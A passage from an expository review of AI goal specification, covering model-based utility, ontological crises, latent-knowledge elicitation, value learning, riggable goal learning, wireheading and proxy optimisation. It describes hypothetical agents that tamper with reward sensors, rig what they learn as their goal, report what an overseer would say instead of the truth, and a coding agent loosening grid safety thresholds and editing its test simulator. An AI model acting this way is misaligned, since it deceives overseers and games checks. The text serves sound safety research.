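The matching step may fail. In the three-switch example, the description would match nothing if the agent could see every switch, and would be ambiguous if two were hidden. Hibbard accepted that an agent in this position would either fail or have to keep learning until it found a match. He did not explain how to match a description such as "John Smith is healthy" to a model of the real world, and assumed that suitable algorithms would be available.

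The model must also be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013), a short note written two years after Ring and Orseau's paper, gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself trying to dry his hair. Hibbard argued that an agent with a bad model would fail in much simpler ways than self-delusion.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) gives some theoretical reason to expect that capable agents will have good models of the world. It argues that an agent able to achieve a wide range of goals must have learned how its environment works, and that this knowledge can in principle be recovered from its behaviour. Savage's theorem does not support so strong a claim, because one can attribute beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts at random and need not have learned anything about the world.

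*Math for AI safety* (2026) gives an example of how an experimenter could recover such a model. An agent scores by curing a patient. It chooses between two treatments, and a hidden variable determines which one works. The experimenter sets this variable to 1 in some share of cases, varies that share, and watches how the agent's choices change. The experimenter can then infer how the agent connects the variable with the cure. A general theorem extends the method to almost all environments that meet certain technical conditions. The experimenter can recover the exact causal structure behind the agent's utility if the agent responds optimally to every such intervention, and an approximate version if the agent falls slightly short.

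The method works only when the experimenter already knows the agent's utility function, and it recovers only the parts of the model that affect that utility. Someone following Hibbard's recipe could use the method during the training phase, when the agent has a goal the designers wrote. But if the training goal did not depend on plants, the experimenter might learn nothing about how the agent represents them.

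Developers might instead try to point the agent at a hidden variable by giving it feedback. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on this approach. They study how to train an agent to report honestly its beliefs about things its developers cannot observe. The training score cannot depend directly on such things, because the developers would have to observe them to calculate it.

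Their example is an agent that labels computer code as correct or incorrect, with a human engineer checking the labels. Even if the engineer makes no mistakes during training, the agent could learn either to report whether the code is correct or to report what the engineer would say. The two goals lead to identical behaviour until the agent meets a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method that selects agents only by their performance in training may produce one that reports what the engineer would say. If the engineer makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, any agent that performs optimally in all circumstances will have this second goal.

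The first theorem establishes a risk that better training methods might reduce. It covers methods that judge an agent only by its behaviour, so developers might still be able to examine the agent's internal workings and reward it for using the right variable. Friedl and colleagues suggest this as a direction for research. They also assume that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables, which is unlikely to hold for an agent that develops its own concepts.

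### When the agent's concepts change

An agent may also start with the right concept and later replace it. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things that an agent's model of the world contains. He imagined an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model without atoms, its utility function refers to something that its model no longer contains.

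De Blanc's solution was to translate the states of the new model into states of the old one and then apply the original utility function. He looked for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that would let either model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. A translation can map one new state to several old ones with different probabilities.

He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. A simple search program, run ten times from random starting points, found a translation that matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one. The agent therefore still wanted to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

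The translation was less clear in the middle, where it matched the new central position with each of the two old middle positions about half the time. If the agent's original goal had been to stand in the second position from the left, the translated goal would have given the new second position a utility of 1 and the central position about 0.5. The original goal doesn't determine whether the central position should get half the utility.

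De Blanc described his method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and the calculation becomes impractical when the models are large. He also noted that AIXI avoids the problem, because its goal refers only to what it receives, and the set of possible observations stays the same when its theories change. Any U defined over histories avoids the problem for the same reason. But if the designers build U by Hibbard's recipe, the problem returns in the matching step, where they would have to specify in advance how to carry the goal over to models nobody has thought of yet.

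### Whose picture of the world?

People have their own models of the world, and these can be wrong too. In *The Pointers Problem*, the researcher John Wentworth described the resulting difficulty: people's values concern things they infer, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, and people want these things to be real. Someone whose friend went missing ten years ago wants the friend to be living happily, even if they will never find out, and merely believing it would not satisfy them.

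An AI that learned goals from people's judgements could easily miss this. Wentworth imagined one that shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks the person to rank them. In some of those worlds a genocide is taking place in a remote country, but the person notices it only if the pictures include news coverage. The AI could conclude that people object to news coverage of mass killings, and so it could prefer unreported killings to reported ones.

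What people value may exist only in their own picture of the world, so an AI cannot always serve it by ignoring their impressions. If someone wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, an accurate model contains no ghosts for the AI to make happy. If the AI adopted the person's model instead, it would predict the world badly. It would have to find what in its own model, if anything, corresponds to the things in the person's model. Wentworth argued that we do not yet know what "correspond" should mean here.

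He thought the problem could be solved in many cases. Trees, for example, form a pattern that occurs all over the Earth, and studying one tree helps to predict others. An alien with a very different model of the world would probably recognise the pattern too.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, made this idea precise. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world but explain them with different hidden variables. Suppose also that each agent's variables account for everything the two parts have in common. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure of working out her variables from Bob's if and only if she could work them out from either part alone.

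Temperature comes close to meeting this condition. In a container of gas at equilibrium, any reasonably large region gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing about one region from the details of a distant one. Bob's variables must capture whatever the two regions share, so they must contain the temperature, even if he has never heard of it. The condition is also necessary, because Bob could use one of the regions as his explanation, and Alice could then translate only if that region alone revealed the value of her variable. The theorem still holds approximately when the conditions are nearly met.

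This gives designers a guarantee only about things that leave the same trace in several places, which may not include everything people value. A stranger can smile while miserable, for example, and nothing else in the world may reveal the misery. Wentworth and Lorell accept that variables of the required kind do not always exist, and that even when they do, two agents would have to work out which words refer to them. The guarantee also requires the agents to make the same predictions about the relevant parts of the world, which is least likely when one of them knows far more than the other.

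In practice, different learners seem to form similar concepts more often than the theory can guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell note that babies learn new words from a few examples and that separately trained neural networks often develop similar internal representations. One might therefore hope that a capable AI will simply understand what people mean by "alive" or "happy".

Understanding a concept would help, but it is different from having that concept as a goal. Suppose an agent's goal is to get a button pressed, and someone promises to press it in return for the design of a power generator. The agent may understand exactly what the person wants and still deliver a design with a dangerous flaw that the person will notice only after pressing the button. The agent's designers would need a way to connect its goal to the concept it has learned.

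### Identifying people

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) considered how much Dewey's change from reward to utility had achieved. They imagined a device inside the agent that observes events and issues rewards. An agent that aims to receive high rewards from the device has a reason to take control of it, a problem called wireheading. An agent that instead uses the device to evaluate its plans in advance gives a low score to the plan of taking control, just as Dewey's agent does to a plan to rewrite U. Demski and Garrabrant observed that "the problem vanishes" with observation-utility agents, whereas a reward maximiser works against every defence its designers try.

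The designers must still specify U. Dewey proposed that the agent learn it over time, but the agent must identify humans before it can learn what they want. Demski and Garrabrant warn that a recogniser that is only good on average could bring back wireheading. For example, an agent that scored the world by the number of contented people it recognised might make lifelike dolls if that were easier than making people contented. Even an agent that identified people correctly might change their wishes instead of fulfilling them.

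Demski and Garrabrant concluded that designers need "stable pointers" to what people value, which would direct the agent to those values without giving it a reason to tamper with the people who hold them. They did not claim to know how to build such pointers.

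## The view that the goal should be learned from evidence

Dewey did not expect anyone to write a complete U by hand, so in *Learning What to Value* he left part of that work to the agent. This agent, a value learner, has to work out from its history which utility function is right.

A value learner treats feedback as evidence about its goal. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group post on Nick Bostrom's work on AI, gives the example of an owner who keeps describing an AI's actions as "friendly". A value learner would take the word as a clue about what the owner wants, whereas a reward maximiser might try to hear it as often as possible. A looped recording of the word would satisfy the reward maximiser, but would teach nothing to a value learner with a sensible idea of evidence.

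### Dewey's final formula

In the notation used so far, a value learner chooses its action like this:

```
a_k = argmax  Σ  P(h | past, a)  ×  Σ  G(u | h) × u(h)
         a    h                     u
```

P is the belief distribution, as before. Each *u* is one utility function from a pool that the designers choose. G is the goal distribution, and G(*u* | *h*) is the probability that *u* is the right utility function, given the history *h*. The inner sum averages a single history's utility under each *u*, weighted by G(*u* | *h*). The outer sum averages the results over histories.

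*value learners and wireheading*, a forum post about the formula, illustrates it with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to someone who is either at home or at work. One candidate utility function rewards delivery to the home and the other delivery to the workplace. Suppose each has a probability of 0.5, a correct delivery scores 1, and phoning first subtracts 0.1. If the drone flies straight to either place, its history contains no evidence about the person's location, so the delivery scores 0.5. The drone will phone first, because its history will then contain the answer, G will favour the right candidate, and the delivery will score 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

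It does so only because G depends on the whole imagined history, including the answer. A drone that judged the future by its present uncertainty would score either destination at 0.5 whatever the person said, so phoning would be worth just 0.4.

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) gives a darker example of this mistake. An agent thinks it equally likely that it ought to bake cakes or kill people, and it can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. Under its present uncertainty, one cake is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and three deaths are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it first asks which goal is right, it is equally likely to end up doing either, so it values asking at 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1. It therefore kills three people without asking. Under Dewey's formula, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks.

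The inner sum produces one number for each history, so it is a utility function over histories. As *value learners and wireheading* points out, a value learner is therefore an observation-utility maximiser with a particular kind of U. Dewey's earlier argument still applies, so the agent has no reason to rewrite G. But its actions help determine the history, which now determines both what the goal is and how fully the agent achieves it.

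The post also warns that value learners work poorly when approximated. A real agent can look only a limited distance ahead. Suppose someone cares only about the next three years and takes out a loan that falls due just after that. In two years they will be worrying about repayment, which spoils the plan, so they would gain now by stopping their future self from looking so far ahead. An agent whose horizon moves forward with time has the same reason to limit how far ahead it will look in future.

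### Can the agent choose its own goal?

Dewey claimed in a footnote that an agent whose probabilities obey the axioms of probability cannot purposefully shift the probability of a utility function. If that were right, a value learner could not deliberately make an easier goal more probable.

The claim resembles a familiar fact about evidence. If an observation *o* may or may not occur, the expected probability of a hypothesis *x* afterwards is

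```
P(x | o) × P(o)  +  P(x | not o) × P(not o)  =  P(x)
```

An image from the garden robot's camera could raise or lower the robot's estimate, but the average stayed the same. Armstrong calls the equivalent rule for goals "conservation of expected ethics". A value learner that follows it may change its mind completely after asking a question, but it cannot expect the question to push it in any particular direction.

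The axioms do not guarantee this rule. They require that, for each history, the probabilities in G are not negative and add up to 1. A designer could satisfy them with a G that, whenever the robot spins round twice, assigns probability 1 to the hypothesis that people want dead plants. Putting goals and histories into a single distribution would not guarantee the rule either, because such a distribution can represent an action as causing a goal, just as it can represent a match as causing a fire.

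Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, work out what else the claim needs. They speak of reward functions, but theirs score complete histories, so they are utility functions in the sense used here. They define two properties of a learning process:

- It is *riggable* if the agent's choice of policy can change the average utility function it expects to end up with.
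- It is *uninfluenceable* if the right utility function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change.

Their main example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. Whatever that parent answers settles the child's goal. Banking is the easier goal to satisfy, so the child gets 10 if it ends up wanting to be a banker and 1 if it ends up wanting to be a doctor. The child can ask only one parent. The rule for learning the goal stays the same throughout, and only the child's beliefs about its parents differ:

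| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, on either career with equal probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

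If the parents agree, the right career is already a fact about the world, and asking either parent reveals it. If the child knows they disagree, it chooses its goal by choosing whom to ask, and it asks its mother. All its probabilities obey the axioms, so this case refutes the footnote as it stands. Armstrong and colleagues then add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother. The child still asks her and gets 9, although asking her is worse whichever career is right.

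When all four combinations are equally likely, neither parent is more likely to say "banker", so the child cannot shift the odds. But no fact about the world makes one career right. Consider the combination in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the mother says "banker", the child becomes certain that banking is right while this combination is still possible, so banking would have to be right in it. If the father says "doctor", then by the same reasoning being a doctor would have to be right in it, which contradicts the first conclusion.

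### How an agent can reverse its goal without changing the odds

Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show that this contradiction matters in practice. If a coin lands heads, the agent plays white and its goal is for white to win. If it lands tails, the agent plays black and its goal is for black to win. Before the toss, the agent can press a switch that swaps the two goals but not the sides.

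Each goal has a probability of one half whether or not the agent presses the switch, so the process is unriggable. The agent still presses it, because it will then play white while wanting black to win, or the other way round, and losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

Armstrong had found the same gap in 2015 and proposed a stricter condition. The agent's actions must leave the expected probability of each utility function unchanged, both overall and given any fact. The chess agent violates this condition because, given that the coin lands heads, pressing the switch lowers the probability that white should win from 1 to 0.

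We can now say what Dewey's footnote needs. For the literal claim to hold, the following sum must be the same for every policy, whatever the past and whichever utility function *u* we choose:

```
Σ  P(h | past, policy) × G(u | h)
h
```

This makes the learning unriggable. To rule out tricks like the chess agent's switch, the designers need to build G from a description of which facts make a goal right:

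```
G(u | h)  =  Σ  F(u | w) × P(w | h)
             w
```

Here *w* is a possible environment, a full account of how the world would respond to anything the agent might do. P(*w* | *h*) is the probability the agent assigns to being in that environment, and F(*u* | *w*) is the probability that *u* is the right goal there. F does not depend on what the agent actually does. G must use the same beliefs about the world as the rest of the formula.

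Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, they can construct an uninfluenceable one that makes the same predictions and has the same average utility function after every history. The construction may need a larger set of possible environments and some odd goals. In the example of the child whose parents' answers have four equally likely combinations, if both parents would say "banker", the correct goal becomes "one and a half times banker minus half of doctor".

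Because the averages match, the agent's best behaviour stays the same. A chess agent rebuilt this way would still lose on purpose. Designers therefore need an F that picks out the right facts, but the mathematics does not determine which facts those are.

### Asking what people would have said

Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose we tell an agent to pursue whatever goal someone will write on a piece of paper in an hour's time. The agent can write an easy goal itself. If we instead tell it to pursue the goal the person would have written had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by writing on the paper, because what it writes is not evidence of what the person would have written.

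More generally, the designers pick a default policy and define the right goal as the one the agent would have learned by following that policy. Whatever the agent then does, the definition of its goal stays the same.

They tested this on a small grid. A robot starts with its father one square to the west, its mother two squares to the east, money one square to the north and a stethoscope one square to the south. Taking the money is worth 10 if banking is the right career, taking the stethoscope is worth 1 if medicine is, and every move subtracts 0.1. A robot that has asked neither parent treats the two careers as equally likely to be right.

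The standard robot accepts the answer of whichever parent it asks first. For the counterfactual robot, the default policy is to walk straight to the mother, so the right career is the one she would name. Both robots learned by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates how much reward each action leads to from each position. The table shows the best behaviour in each case, scored by the mother's answer:

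| What the robot believes | Standard robot | Counterfactual robot |
|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Takes the money at once: 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking: −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him: 2.45 | Asks the mother and obeys her: 5.0 |
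| The parents agree, on either career | Asks the father and obeys him: 5.2 | Asks the father and obeys him: 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard robot already knows what its mother will say but walks over to hear it, because only a spoken answer changes its goal. In the second, it knows that either parent would say "doctor", so it avoids them. It then values taking the money at 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Dewey's formula does not prevent this, because a G that leaves the odds at one half until somebody speaks is a valid probability distribution.

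The counterfactual scores are partly a matter of definition, because the table treats the mother's answer as correct. The experiment shows that the robot stops gaming the question, but the designers still have to decide whose answer counts. They also have to define "asking" and "parent", which raises the same matching problem as Hibbard's recipe.

Another drawback is that people lose some control over the agent. Armstrong and colleagues accept that a learning process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. Designers can prevent the agent from manipulating the outcome by settling everything in advance, but this also makes the outcome hard for people to correct.

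*value learners and wireheading* suggests a quick check for any such design, which is to ask whether the agent would gain by pressing a magic button that rewrites human brains. If its goal depends on what people end up saying, it probably would.

### Reward as evidence

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) tries to keep the convenience of reward without giving the agent a reason to take control of it. In the paper's model, the agent acts and changes the state of the world. A person who has the true utility function scores that state and sends the score as a reward. If the agent has tampered with its sensor, the number it receives may differ from the one the person sent. The agent uses the number it receives to rule out every candidate utility function that would have given the state a different score.

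Treating rewards as evidence about the utility function is not enough to stop a value learner from maximising reward. Once the agent has received a reward of 1, every remaining candidate utility function scores the current state at 1, so that state's expected utility is also 1.

Suppose a chess program thinks there is a 2/3 chance that it should avoid losing and a 1/3 chance that it should try to lose. It can either lose or steer the game to a neutral position. The neutral position scores 0 under both goals, while losing scores −1 under the likelier goal and 1 under the other. If the program loses and also jams its sensor at 1, the evidence will appear to prove that it was supposed to lose. It would then score 1, so it prefers this to the neutral position.

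Everitt and Hutter add the constraint that the agent may take an action only if two of its predictions agree for every state the action might lead to. The first, from its world model, is the probability that it will receive each possible reward in that state. The second, from its goal distribution, is the probability that the state deserves that reward.

In the chess example, the world model predicts with certainty that a jammed sensor will read 1, but the goal distribution assigns a probability of only 1/3 to a loss deserving 1, so the constraint rules out jamming the sensor. Everitt and Hutter prove that, among the permitted actions, the agent scores each outcome by its initial goal distribution. Under that distribution, losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the program prefers the neutral position.

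The agent can learn without the designers having to list the ways of tampering with a sensor. Seeing milk in the fridge should count as evidence that there is milk in it, but the decision to look should not be evidence either way.

In a toy experiment with five world states, four sensor settings and ten candidate utility functions, an ordinary reward maximiser always chose the setting that kept the sensor stuck at its highest reading. The constrained agent avoided that setting. In most versions, the constraint allowed only actions that kept the sensor working normally.

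The proof covers an agent that acts once and receives one reward. It also requires the two predictions to agree whenever nobody has tampered with anything, and building such a pair for a realistic agent remains an open problem. The constraint also allows some tampering. In a neutral position, the chess program could jam its sensor at 0, because both predictions are 0. It would gain nothing from this, but it could still do it by accident.

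### What behaviour can reveal

People seldom give numerical rewards, but their everyday actions are also evidence of their goals. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers a reward function that would explain a person's actions. Its developers usually assumed that the person pursues their goals well, or does so apart from random mistakes.

Real people make systematic mistakes, so an observer has to infer both what they want and how they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns that reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward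 function.

A gardener who waters a plant every morning may be good at gardening and want the plant to live. They may instead want it dead, but be so bad at pursuing their aims that they always do the opposite of what would help. Or they may want nothing and water it out of habit. With a suitable planner, each account fits everything the gardener does or would do in any situation, so we cannot tell which is true by observing more.

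Armstrong and Mindermann show that it does not help here to prefer the simpler theory, as scientists often do when several theories fit the same data. Reversing both the goal and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the description only slightly longer, so we cannot use simplicity to tell wanting a living plant from wanting a dead one. The account on which the gardener wants nothing is close to the simplest possible, because it does little more than describe the behaviour.

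They also argue, without a formal proof, that any account people would find reasonable is more complicated. It has to include facts about human error, such as the experimental finding that irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. It would also have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

If we assume perfect planning, a milder ambiguity remains. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), an expert's behaviour determines a reward function only up to a "potential", a bonus for reaching certain states that the expert loses on leaving them. Such bonuses do not change what the expert should do, so we cannot infer them from behaviour.

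The ambiguity causes trouble when an observer makes the wrong assumption about how someone plans. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model can then fit the person's behaviour perfectly and still give the wrong rewards. If we assumed that a student never thinks ahead, we would conclude from their revision that they enjoy revising. We would discover the mistake only if the exam were cancelled and they stopped. The paper also notes that some predictions about changed circumstances hold even when the data leave the rewards uncertain, so an agent may not always need to work out what the rewards are.

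### Assumptions, richer evidence and reasons

People infer each other's wishes every day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation. They call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a few simple ones would let an AI infer the rest.

The usual assumption is noisy rationality, under which a person is more likely to choose an option the more they value it. Under this assumption, people's choices can show how much they want things as well as what they want most. In one common version, someone who picks thrillers three times as often as comedies values them about 1.1 units more, and someone who picks them nine times as often values them about 2.2 units more.

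Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, prove that what an observer can learn depends on this choice. They consider someone who is still discovering what they like, such as a viewer who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. If we assume only that the viewer's average shortfall from their best choice shrinks towards zero, an observer can identify a good choice by copying the viewer's latest one. But no method can guarantee a good estimate of how much the viewer likes the alternatives, because the viewer may hardly ever choose them again. If we instead assume that the viewer becomes noisily rational, the observer can estimate how much the viewer likes each kind of film.

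An agent that has to take risks on people's behalf needs the scale, as the walker with the umbrella did. The stronger assumption provides it, but will lead the agent to wrong conclusions if people's mistakes are systematic.

Another reply is to look at reasoning as well as behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice has a very strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have inferred from his confidence that his hand is better. Her call fits both explanations, but her calculations would differ, so someone who could inspect them might be able to tell which explanation is right.

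The observer would still have to know which part of Alice's brain represents the cards and which represents Bob's confidence. Watching her in other games would help in practice, though only because we already assume a lot about how people think.

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, models why people value things. He starts from the same ambiguity. If Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shelf, he may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. If we already know that Ben hates anchovies, a mistake is the more likely explanation.

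De Font-Reaulx is more concerned with preferences that people never get a chance to show. Most people would hate to find a scorpion in their bedroom, but few have had to run away from one. An observer can predict this dislike from other things they value, such as their health. Similarly, if Miriam gets a flu vaccine, we can infer that she wants to avoid flu and then predict her attitude to other ways of avoiding it.

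He calculates the value of a means from the difference it makes. Suppose having flu is worth −100 to Miriam and staying well is worth 0, and she believes that the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 8%. Being vaccinated is then worth −8 − (−20) = 12 to her. If she believed she was already immune, being vaccinated would be worth nothing to her.

De Font-Reaulx objects that an ordinary utility function records how much Miriam values the vaccine but leaves out why. Dewey's formula can include the reason in the goal distribution G, which can give a low probability to any candidate that assigns value to vaccination but none to avoiding flu. This would help a value learner extend a few known wishes to situations nobody has met. It does not avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because it assumes that Miriam chooses means she believes will serve her ends.

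It also leaves open what to do when those beliefs are false. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of someone who smokes only because they wrongly think it does them almost no harm. An agent could understand this person's behaviour, beliefs and reasons completely and still not know whether to help them smoke, unless its designers had built an answer into G.

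## The view that any fixed goal turns harmful when pursued strongly enough

Dewey claimed that a suitable U exists, and value learning is one proposal for finding it. Neither guarantees that people will have the right U when they switch on a powerful agent. They will probably have a proxy, meaning a utility or reward function that only approximates what they want. A maximiser looks for the histories with the highest proxy scores. If some terrible history has far too high a score, a capable enough agent will find it, while a weaker agent with the same proxy might do a lot of good.

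Suppose an agent must choose among 1,000 plans, each of which people would score from 0 to 10. The agent uses a proxy for those scores, which is accurate for 999 of the plans. The remaining plan is a disaster that people would score 0, but its proxy score is 11. An agent that picked at random would choose the disaster one time in 1,000, but a maximiser chooses it every time. Economists use the name Goodhart's law for the general pattern that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it.

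The law has exceptions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that a proxy can correlate with the true goal in ordinary conditions and still have its maximum somewhere else, but adds that not every proxy becomes harmful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), which classifies errors in training rewards, explains that overrating a bad output is dangerous only if it scores higher than the output that is really best. If the proxy had scored the disaster at 9 and the best plan at 10, the maximiser would not have chosen the disaster. Such an error could still slow training, because the agent may linger near the overrated output.

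A small error in a reward function can do great harm if the agent can collect the mistaken reward repeatedly. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent earns a large reward, M, for reaching its real goal, and must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The proxy reward is the same, except that it adds M/20 for each step spent in a state that is useful only on the way to the goal. If a round trip takes 100 steps, reaching the goal earns about M/100 per step, so the agent scores more on the proxy by staying in the intermediate state for ever.

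### Leaving something out

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an early version of the argument in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He imagined a mind that had almost all human values but lacked boredom. It might spend the rest of time replaying a single, highly optimised experience. Yudkowsky argued that losing any one of several values would make the future worthless, though he did not think this of every value.

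*On the fragility of values* replies that values are fragile while someone is still defining them, but fairly robust once the definition is complete. Suppose an agent maximises the true utility function plus an unrelated function that ranges from 0 to 1. It will give up at most one unit of true utility for the addition, a small loss if the stakes are large. Someone responding to the post added that things nobody aims for may still appear as by-products, as carbon dioxide does in the modern economy. Leaving out a value is therefore worst when the agent can gain by destroying what it protects.

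*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case. In the model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the agent's proxy includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond a certain point the agent can increase one only by reducing another.

Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement because they are easier to measure. The table uses illustrative starting values and assumes that no attribute can fall below 0.

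| State | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 18.8 |
| Best for people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Best by the proxy | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

If the system moves resources steadily towards revenue and engagement, people gain at first and then lose more than they gained. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that true utility eventually fell no matter which two attributes they put in the proxy.

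They prove that if the agent settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. Otherwise, the agent could reduce one further and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes. They also give a condition under which true utility eventually falls below any given level. Roughly, going too far in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to get bad enough to cause the fall.

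In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth argues that this condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because even the minimum of an omitted attribute may be fairly harmless. In his example, true utility is the sum of two attributes, happiness and beauty. An agent that maximises happiness alone ends with a total of about 4.25, so people lose if they start with 3 of each (a total of 6) but gain if they start with 2 of each (a total of 4).

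The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. A proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Unbounded utility functions also cause problems for decisions under uncertainty, which is an independent reason to prefer bounded ones.

Neth proposes a simpler condition called Actual Balance. It holds when some attribute that the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and any possible state with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than today. Maximising the proxy then leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The condition seems to describe many real situations reasonably well, but the result still covers only where the process ends. The agent might take centuries to get there, or other forces might prevent it from ever gaining that much control over the omitted attribute.

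### How much would a designer have to specify?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) asks how much information a designer would have to give a very capable agent for its goal to be safe. In the paper's model, the designer has a true reward function that scores every possible outcome between −1 and 1, and gives the agent a proxy for it. The agent then learns exactly how the world works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

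In their main example, an outcome is a whole series of future observations. The mathematics does not require this, so an outcome could also be one of Dewey's histories, which include the agent's actions.

They define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. One agent knows nothing about the world or what people want, and acts at random. The other understands the world perfectly but maximises a random reward function. If each controls a humanoid robot, the first robot falls over and lies there. The second may rearrange the world to produce whatever images its reward function scores highly, which probably leaves nothing that people value.

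Marklund and colleagues use "contemporary value" to mean the expected true reward from the best random-style policy, because it represents life before anyone used the AI. They use "primordial value" to mean the expected true reward for the best random reward function. They call an agent's performance catastrophic if its expected true reward falls below a threshold between these two values.

Random behaviour is safe in this model because doing serious damage takes skill. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If it typed at random, nobody would accept its changes. A competent agent trying to minimise recorded outages might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator used to test its work. This could cause a catastrophic blackout.

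They assume that random behaviour is safe in the kinds of world they have in mind, and do not derive this from anything more basic. The assumption is plausible for an agent that starts with no power, but would be less plausible for one already connected to the controls of the electricity grid.

Their first theorem gives a minimum for the information that a safe proxy must contain about the true reward function:

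```
bits  ≥  (1 / p)  ×  D

D  =  V × log2(V / B)  +  (1 − V) × log2((1 − V) / (1 − B))
```

V is the safety threshold. B is a baseline equal to the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, so it is close to zero when a random goal almost always leads to a worthless outcome. The second factor, D, measures how hard it is to identify a safe outcome.

A capable agent that tries to bring about a given outcome has some probability of succeeding, averaged over the worlds it might be in. Attainability, *p*, is the highest such probability for any outcome. If *p* is small, the designer cannot just name one good outcome, because it will probably turn out to be impossible.

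A simplified version of the proof shows why the two factors multiply. Suppose all outcomes are divided at random into a million piles, and only one pile is attainable in the real world. The designer does not know which pile it is, but the agent will find out and then choose the outcome in it that scores highest on the proxy. For the proxy to be reasonably safe, the highest-scoring outcome must be good in a large share of the piles, so the designer has to supply information about each of them.

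### Putting numbers into the bound

Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, the baseline is 0.01 and the attainability is one in a million. Then

```
D     =  0.5 × log2(0.5 / 0.01)  +  0.5 × log2(0.5 / 0.99)
      =  2.82 − 0.49  =  2.33 bits

bits  ≥  1,000,000 × 2.33  =  about 2.3 million
```

That is about 0.3 megabytes, less than a typical phone photo. The theorem gives only a minimum, so 0.3 megabytes may not be enough. But with these numbers, the theorem gives no reason to think that specifying a safe goal is impractical.

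The minimum rises slowly as safe outcomes become rarer, because D depends on the logarithm of the baseline. If the baseline were 10^-100, D would be about 165 bits and the minimum about 21 megabytes.

Marklund and colleagues give a far larger estimate. They suggest that specifying one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. The designer would then have to supply millions or billions of terabytes, which they reasonably call prohibitive.

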